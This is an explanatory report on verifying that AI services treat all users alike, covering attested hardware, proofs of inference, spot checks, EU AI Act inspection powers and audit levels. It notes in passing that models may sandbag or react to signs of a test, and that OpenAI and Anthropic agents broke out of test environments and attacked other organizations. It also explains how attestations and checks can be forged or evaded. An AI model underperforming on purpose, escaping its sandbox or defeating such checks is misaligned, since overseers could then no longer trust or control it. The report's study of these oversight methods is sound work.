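Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor built to isolate a computation from the machine's operator. Their design combines an Intel or AMD processor with an Nvidia graphics chip. The processor runs a virtual machine whose memory the operator can't read or alter. The graphics chip does the heavy arithmetic and exchanges data with the virtual machine over a protected channel.

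When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures, or fingerprints, the core of the operating system and its startup options. A program in that core then checks the disk, which holds the inference software and any settings stored with it, such as a fixed system prompt. The inference software checks the fingerprint of the weights. It also generates its own encryption key so that users can connect directly to it.

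The user's software has to confirm that the chipmaker's signature on the attestation is valid, that the measurement matches the published software, and that the key securing the encrypted connection belongs to the attested program. Without the key check, a provider could show a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests running at once, the protected system produced 943 tokens per second, against 971 without protection, a loss of 2.9%. With a single request, the loss was 15%. Protection delayed the first token of an answer by 6 to 11 milliseconds.

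Those costs are small, but they are for a small model. The largest models run on many chips at once, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues reported in *Attestable Audits* (2025) that the technology did not yet support this. In 2026, Apple decided to run its most demanding requests on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, which suggests that attested inference is becoming practical for larger models.

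### Fingerprints of secret weights

The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but their cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is typically only 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so if the attestations for a user in Lagos and a user in London contain the same hash, the same weights answered both.

The hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, since 32 bytes can't hold a copy of them and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open model. For a closed one, Cai and colleagues treat the product's name as an alias for one particular hash. Outsiders can then check that the model hasn't changed without knowing what it is, and equal treatment requires only that everyone get the same model. The provider must also show everyone the same published hash, which a transparency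 log like Apple's is meant to ensure.

Comparing hashes is a very strict test of sameness. If a provider runs a compressed copy of the model during busy hours, that copy has its own hash even if its answers are nearly identical, so the provider has to publish both hashes and say who gets which version. Every update also changes the hash, and nobody can tell from the new hash whether the update fixed a small bug or trained the model to mislead journalists.

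### Known programs and impartial programs

Suppose the service computes each answer as

y = F(W, s, x, u, r)

where F is the program, W the weights, s the settings, x the request, u whatever the program receives about the user, and r the random numbers that help choose each token. Attestation can show that F, W and s are the same for everyone. Equal treatment also requires that changing u leaves the distribution of y unchanged, and attestation can't show that.

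For example, F might look up each account number in a table and, for 50 accounts, add a system-prompt instruction to answer carelessly. Every customer would still connect to the same program with the same weights, so the attestation would be accurate and every customer's check would succeed.

Someone therefore has to read the program and follow the account data through it. Cai and colleagues say the inference software must be open source, even if the weights stay secret. This check is easiest if the program never receives an account number. A separate billing service could confirm that the customer has paid and pass on only a yes or no. If a provider won't publish its code, an auditor could read it privately and announce the measurement of the version that passed, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

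The program can receive data over the network after the measurement, including stored memories, search results and switches for product experiments. An inspector who reads the code can check what kinds of data the program accepts, but not every future entry.

The position of the measured boundary matters just as much. In the Berkeley design, the user's encrypted connection ends inside the protected machine, so the provider's other computers can't read or alter the text. Everything that needs the text must therefore be inside too, including the system prompt, safety classifiers, output filters and any routing step that reads the request to choose a model. If the connection ended at an ordinary web server, that server could add a hostile sentence to one customer's request before forwarding it, and the attestation would still be valid.

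A well-placed attestation boundary would have helped the programmers whom OpenAI rerouted to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. If each answer had come with a hash of the weights that produced it, their software could have detected the switch immediately, without searching log files. The hash would not have shown whether OpenAI's reason for the switch was fair.

A model with attested weights can also respond differently to identity signals in the text, such as writing style, but attestation would make tests for this much more useful. Without attestation, a test shows only how the service treats the tester. If everyone gets the same F, W and s, and inspection shows that F ignores u, a result from one account applies to every account. A tester could then run every paired prompt from a single, openly academic account, because the provider couldn't give that account a different model even if it recognized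 it.

### Attested evaluations

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge put the auditor's tests inside the secure hardware as well. The auditor uploads encrypted test questions and scoring code, and the provider uploads encrypted weights. Neither can see what the other uploaded. The hardware runs the tests, releases a single overall result, and signs a statement that binds the result to the hashes of the weights, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

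Users then talk to a model in another protected machine, which loads weights only if their hash matches that of the audited model. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result. This prevents a provider from presenting an unbiased model during an audit while serving users a biased one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice fairwashing.

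The prototype used standard benchmarks of knowledge, summarization and toxic language, none of which tests for unequal treatment. An auditor could instead load thousands of paired prompts with stated identities, or writing samples from journalists who fear that a provider is targeting them. The provider would not see the list, so it could not train the model to behave well on those names. The model might still react to signs of a test. The evaluation would also have to send requests through the code that serves the public, or the result would not show how that code handles accounts.

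The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it was slow because it used ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second at $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. Most of that gap comes from the lack of a graphics chip, since enclaves only roughly doubled the cost of running on the same type of processor. The slowdowns Cai and colleagues measured suggest that a version on protected graphics chips would be far cheaper.

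Schnabl and colleagues also let a provider have a compressed copy of a model audited and then serve the full one, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. This is a weakness when checking for unequal treatment of users, because the two sets of weights differ and a hidden condition in the full model might be lost in compression.

### Forged attestations

Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* (October 2025) that an attacker with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of the latest Intel and AMD server chips. The attacker can forge Intel attestations and make an AI workload appear to run under Nvidia's protections when it doesn't. According to the paper, the equipment costs under $1,000.

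Intel and AMD published advisories but said their products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. That position makes sense for a company that rents a server in a guarded data center and mainly fears hackers. It is much less reassuring when the customer wants evidence against the provider, because the provider or its host often controls physical access to the server.

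A provider that could forge attestations could run any program and still show users the expected measurement. It would need only a few machines with forged attestations to mistreat a few people, because an ordinary API, unlike Apple's service, can route chosen customers' requests to those machines.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix its current chips. They describe two safeguards that several blockchain projects are now adopting. One requires evidence that a machine is physically inside a secure cloud data center. The other accepts only individual processors on a list of those known to be in safe places.

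Both safeguards work best when the AI company rents its machines from a separate cloud company, because the two would then have to cooperate to cheat. A company that trains the model and owns the data center would be vouching for itself. An outside body could inspect the site and keep the list of processors, but someone would have to make sure that nobody tampered with the machines between visits.

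Requiring attestations from several vendors, as Apple does for parts of its new system, makes forgery harder. A related approach is to repeat an audit on several kinds of secure hardware so that users can choose which one to trust, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken chip can then leak the weights or the test questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the secrets behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the user's request. The user's computer can check the proof without having the weights.

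To build the proof, the provider records the intermediate values of the computation as whole numbers that must satisfy known equations. Many systems then encode this record with an error-correcting code, which spreads the effect of any false value across the whole encoded record. The checker can then catch a false computation by examining a few random places.

Until recently, building proofs was far too slow for large models. A 2024 system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each token it writes, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, according to an estimate repeated in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

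By November 2026 proofs were practical for occasional use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Anthropic released it as an open-source prototype (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*) and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for somewhat smaller open models. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) worked with much smaller ones on a single ordinary processor.

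| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | about 14 minutes for one pass (projected) | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | about 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary processing, although the two baselines differ. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times among other published systems whose developers reported one.

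A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of each token, but it leaks information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof confirms only one output token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard.

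Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic, which rounds differently from run to run, with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's whole-number version has the same most likely token as the original model at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's does at 91% to 93%. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to the public, because it couldn't prove answers from the original.

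### Limits of a valid proof

A cryptographic proof can be stronger evidence of equal treatment than an attestation. Suppose the proof shows that y = F(W, s, x, r), where x is exactly what the user sent and F is a published function with no input for the account. Then the account number could have affected the answer only through the random numbers r.

Because of that exception, a provider could send a harmful answer to a chosen person with a valid proof. If 1% of a model's possible answers to a question are harmful, a provider that can try 300 values of r has a 95% chance of finding one. Sable avoids this by deriving r partly from a number that the customer supplies. FlashProve doesn't check how the provider chose among possible tokens.

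Hidden instructions are another way a provider could treat users differently. Song, an independent researcher, proposes a system that commits to the provider's hidden prompts along with the weights and the rule for choosing tokens. The provider then can't secretly add a line for one customer. But because the prompts stay secret, the provider could still use them to make the model give weaker code to anyone who mentions a certain employer, and every proof would be valid. The first version also leaves out separate safety classifiers, which could block or reroute some users' requests.

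*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) adds that such a proof ties an answer to the committed secret weights, not to any outside reference or to the company's advertised model size. This is a serious problem for customers who want to know what they are paying for, but it matters less for equal treatment, as long as everyone gets the same commitment.

Song's system gains speed by checking random parts of each computation, so it is poorly suited to catching small, targeted changes. At the default setting, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose that threshold to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small edits made after the full computation. But an attacker might want to change only one number in a 500-token answer about medicine, which is 0.2% of the tokens. Lowering the threshold to 10%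 makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work and would still allow nearly 50 altered tokens in that answer.

### Spot checks

A provider could reduce the computing time by proving only a random sample of its answers. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound, if 1% of answers are false, 300 random checks would catch at least one false answer with about 95% probability. At Sable's slowdown, proving one answer in 100 would add 41% to 50% to the time spent computing the answers, and proving one in 1,000 would add 4% to 5%.

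Like random test accounts, random checks would probably miss a rare target. If a provider falsifies every answer to one user in a million, and all users send equally many requests, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of including a falsified answer. A 95% chance would require about three million checks.

A targeted user who can demand a proof needs only one check if the provider alters all of their answers, and about 300 if it alters only 1%. At Sable's price, 300 checks would cost about $19. Giving every user the right to check their own answers therefore protects rare targets far better than enlarging a central sample.

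Such a right would require users to wait until they receive answers before choosing which to check, so that the provider can't behave well only when it expects a check. The provider would have to sign each answer when sending it, so that it can't later prove a different one. Refusing to supply a proof would have to count against the provider, although even an honest system may occasionally fail to produce one. Song's target is at most about one failure per million answers, which would make a second refusal to the same user very suspicious. Delayed proofs also suit the current technology, and Wang recommends NanoZK for audits and sampling, not live chat.

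Attestation takes little enough computation that every user's software can check every answer, so it also works when targets are rare. However, someone with access to the machine could forge an attestation. A service could attest every answer and let users demand cryptographic proofs of a few. A forged attestation wouldn't help the provider produce those proofs, and if the provider didn't know which answers users would pick, it would risk exposure each time it cheated.

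Some faster checks don't require a full proof. In a method from Anchuri and colleagues, the provider commits to a record of the computation and then reveals a few random paths through it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it reveals parts of the model and is meant to detect only a model that behaves very differently from the promised one.

Karvonen and colleagues instead have a verifier run the model again with the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and 300 tokens are enough to detect heavily compressed weights almost perfectly. The check should also detect a hostile line added to one user's prompt, because the answer would no longer follow from the declared prompt. It might miss a single altered number, since it combines scores from many tokens. The verifier also needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which a customer of a closed service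 doesn't have. Only the provider, or an inspector who can demand access to all three, can therefore run the check on a closed model.

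## The European Commission's power to inspect models

An inspector who can demand the weights, the full prompt and the random seed can check far more than any customer can. In Europe, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the best legal claim to them. Since August 2, 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand access to commercial models. Lawmakers wrote the article for dangerous models and companies that break the Act, so it is not well suited to investigating unequal treatment of users.

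### Grounds, inspectors and fines

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the office may evaluate such a model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the documents and answers it has demanded are insufficient. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

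A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing access, but the text of Article 101 applies the same ceiling to every offense it lists, including giving the office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

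### Access up to an employee's level

Article 92 itself mentions only APIs and other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, specifies that the Commission may ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system during an interaction, and to have every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed. Inspectors therefore shouldn't have to work slowly to avoid setting off bot detection, as researchers with ordinary accounts do.

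Outside evaluators usually get much less access. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, points out that they typically work through an API and can't examine a model's internals. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its setup could not reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed, and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results.

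Access to a provider's internal systems matters even more for detecting unequal treatment, because random test accounts will probably miss a special rule that covers only a few accounts. An inspector who can open the provider's file of rules can find such a rule.

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the clause on employee access, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The group argued that the standard would vary between providers and asked instead for access "necessary and proportionate" to the evaluation. The objection is reasonable, since companies differ in how much they let their own staff see. The final regulation keeps the clause but requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

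### Switching off the logs

Article 2(3) of the regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this rule because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behavior to them. Without logs, the provider also can't study the inspector's questions afterward to prepare for the next inspection.

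When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state the purpose of the evaluation and the means of access, so the provider knows that a test is coming and roughly what it is about. If the inspector then uses credentials issued by the provider, the service can recognize them as each request arrives and treat that request differently, without recording anything.

Switching off logs can distort the test. OpenAI's restrictions on flagged accounts depended on a running tally of earlier requests. If the system doesn't record the inspector's requests, the tally stays at zero and the inspector never sees how the service treats a flagged account. The inspector would have to set the tally by hand, which the power to change the system's state should allow.

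The Commission also has to confirm that the logging is off. The draft of March 2026 would have let it order a provider to "disable and remove" logging measures, while the final text has only "disable." A provider can secretly turn a disabled tool back on, so an inspector would need to check the servers throughout the evaluation.

The surest way for the Commission to test a model without the provider recognizing the tester is to run a copy of the weights and serving software on computers the Commission controls. The provider then cannot react to the tester, although the model might still detect a test from its wording. A clean result would apply only to that copy until someone showed that the public service runs the same weights and software.

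### Equal treatment and the Act's grounds

Neither ground for an evaluation mentions equal treatment. If a journalist complained of getting worse answers than other people, the AI Office would have to connect the complaint to an obligation in the Act or to a systemic risk.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and Article 55 adds duties for the most capable ones, such as managing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Neither article requires a provider to answer all users alike. The most promising route to enforcement may be to show that a provider misled the AI Office. If the office asks which components adapt a model's answers to the user and the provider leaves one out, that omission could be an offense under Article 101 even if the difference in treatment is legal. The office would still have to show why it needed that information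 to check compliance.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, provided that the harm can spread at scale. A model might qualify if it gave worse medical advice to an ethnic minority across Europe or slanted its answers about an election by region. A model that sabotaged one person probably would not qualify. The Commission therefore has the weakest grounds for inspection when a model targets very few people, which is also when outside tests are most likely to miss the problem.

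### Routing, system prompts and the Digital Omnibus

Unequal treatment can also come from parts of the service outside the weights, such as routing, system prompts, stored memory and filters. It is unclear whether Article 92 covers them, because it gives access to a "model." The Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, treats a model as something that developers can integrate into systems and applications. On that reading, a router that chooses between two models belongs to the surrounding system.

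The implementing regulation doesn't mention routing or system prompts, but it does include source code, the hosting infrastructure and the state of the system during an interaction. A provider could hardly give an inspector all of these without revealing its routing rules. The broad reading, which covers routing and system prompts, therefore seems better, but a provider could reasonably argue against it, and a court might have to decide.

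A provider can't avoid the Act by offering a model only inside its own app. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that such a model generally still counts as on the market.

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office a second route to these components. Article 75 already let the office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the model inside it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, the amended article makes the office the only supervisor of such systems and also covers systems and models developed by different companies in the same group. Exceptions include some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The office now supervises the ChatGPT and Claude apps, including their routers,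 prompts and filters, but generally not apps that unrelated companies build on OpenAI's API.

This change gives the office authority over the whole product but does not add a duty to treat users alike. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The rules that already apply to an ordinary chatbot are mainly transparency requirements and a list of banned practices, such as exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause serious harm. Neither would stop a provider from secretly making its model write worse code for a rival's engineers.

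### Use of the powers in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the office.

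In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). In early December it was still assessing the replies and, according to a spokesperson, had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Bloomberg expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January.

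The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation by then. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but there is no sign that it was acting under Article 92. Four months without an evaluation is weak evidence about whether the Commission is willing to use the power, because it can lawfully evaluate compliance only after information requests have proved insufficient.

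### An illustrative inspection

If the AI Office had grounds to look for user-conditional behavior, an inspection might have four steps:

1. **List every component that reads an identity signal.** The inspector searches the source code for each place where a program reads an account number, country or payment method. To check the list, the inspector gives a test account an unusual value, such as an invented country code, and sees where it turns up in the running system.
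2. **Review that code and its data.** Harmless-looking code can apply rules from a table, so the inspector asks for all the rules, including expired ones, and the number of accounts each covers. Sorting by that number puts the most narrowly targeted rules at the top. The inspector then compares each rule with the provider's declared conditions.
3. **Replay logged requests with the identity fields swapped.** The text of each request stays the same while the account, country or plan changes.
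4. **Compare the inspected copy with live traffic.** This tests whether the system under inspection is the one that serves the public.

The third step is much more powerful than an outside paired test. Let g(x, u) be everything the service prepares before the weights process request x from user u, namely the finished prompt, the choice of model and the settings. If g(x, u) = g(x, v), the weights receive the same input for both users. The inspector can compare g(x, u) and g(x, v) directly, as a tester could with requests captured on Apple's devices, so a single replay can reveal a difference.

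Replays also take little computation, because the model doesn't have to write anything. If a provider targets one account in 10,000, and only one request in 100 triggers the different treatment, replaying 300 requests as each of 30,000 existing customers would have about a 94% chance of exposing it. Those nine million replays would take about 25 hours on one machine, at a hundredth of a second each. No outside tester could open 30,000 accounts that convincingly resemble those of real customers.

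The inspector would need to test stored memory and output filters separately. Memory makes prompts differ by design, so the inspector would first replay requests with memory empty and then examine how the service uses it. Output filters act on the model's answers, so the inspector would pass the same set of answers through them under different identities. Swapping account fields also can't reveal whether the weights make the model treat writing styles differently. To detect that, the inspector would need pairs of prompts that differ only in style, and the auditing tools that work best with access to the weights.

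Logged requests contain private conversations, so the inspector could run the replays inside the provider's system and take away only the mismatches, with personal details removed. Invented requests would protect privacy better, but they would miss triggers nobody had thought of.

For the last step, the inspector could collect answers from ordinary accounts unknown to the provider, or from volunteers who fear that they are targets. The inspector would wait until afterward to demand the stored prompt, model version and seed behind each answer, and would then run the model again. This spot check would expose a common substitution but could miss a rare one. Attested hardware could continuously link the inspected system to the live one.

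### Voluntary audits and the AI Assurance Levels

A company can also invite auditors in without waiting for a regulator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | Typical access | Protection against deception | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
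| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | Auditors take most company statements at face value | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | Partial internal access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Auditors gather direct evidence but assume no active deception | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, training data and decisions | Detects most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
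| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Aims to detect active deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

An AAL-2 audit could probably catch a provider that treats users differently by mistake or under an undisclosed policy that it does not try to hide. Auditors at this level also check that the model they examine is the one the provider has deployed. A provider that hides a routing rule could still pass, because the auditors assume the parts they sample are representative.

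AAL-4 is for that kind of provider. Several independent teams would each have full access to the provider and share no dependencies. They would verify the hardware, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and try to defeat their own verification methods. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for disclosing computing power that the provider had hidden. Such an audit could in principle support a claim of equal treatment even if the provider were determined to cheat, but nobody could carry one out when Brundage and colleagues proposed it.

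These audits also do not clearly cover equal treatment. They focus on misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social effects such as addiction, and a company deliberately targeting its own customers does not fit neatly into any of those categories. However, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies make special versions for particular customers, sometimes with different guardrails, and that audits at higher levels should cover more of a company's systems.

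Article 92 can provide access as deep as AAL-3, though without a guarantee of years of monitoring. Its main advantage is that the Commission can compel access, whereas a company can decline a voluntary audit or influence its scope, timing and publication. But a voluntary audit needs no legal grounds, so a provider that wanted to show its customers that it treats them alike could commission one and define the question exactly.

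### Outdated findings, hidden components and scarce staff

An inspection shows how a service behaved during a particular period. The day after the inspectors left, a provider could add a rule that treats 50 accounts differently. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the system changes in ways that matter. Uuk asked the Commission to match the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk, but the final regulation sets no such standard.

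Inspectors also depend on the provider to tell them what exists. In an open letter summarized in Uuk's newsletter, three civil-society groups argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Searching the code helps only if the provider hands over all of it. An employee may be the best source on a missing component, as Uber's employees were for Greyball, and the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool.

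The office may not have enough people for this work. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The policy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has also given the office more systems to supervise.

Many qualified evaluators have worked for AI companies or may want to. The regulation requires outside experts to declare their interests, and the Commission must consider their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk also wanted to ban experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an assessment, so that nobody would write a favorable one in the hope of a job, but the final text has no such ban.

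### Secret findings and the case for confidentiality

The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. If the AI Office inspected ChatGPT and found no undeclared differences, users might never learn of it and would have no more reason to trust the service than before. Uuk recommended publishing a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed.

Secrecy would be more useful for people who complain. Uuk warns that a company that reports its model supplier could suffer "degraded model access" in retaliation, which would itself be a form of treating users differently. Uuk asked for a rule to keep complainants' identities confidential, but the final regulation doesn't include one.

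The case for keeping the technical details confidential is strong. An inspector would see model weights that others might want to steal, private conversations, and the thresholds that trigger security measures. Attackers who knew those thresholds could stay just below them. Publishing the test questions would also help providers prepare for the next inspection. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by examining confidential records and publishing only their conclusions.

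A published summary could likewise list the versions and dates that the inspectors covered, the identity signals they swapped, the components they could not examine, and any undeclared differences they found. Customers could then judge how far the findings applied to them, and the provider would not have to reveal its code or security thresholds.
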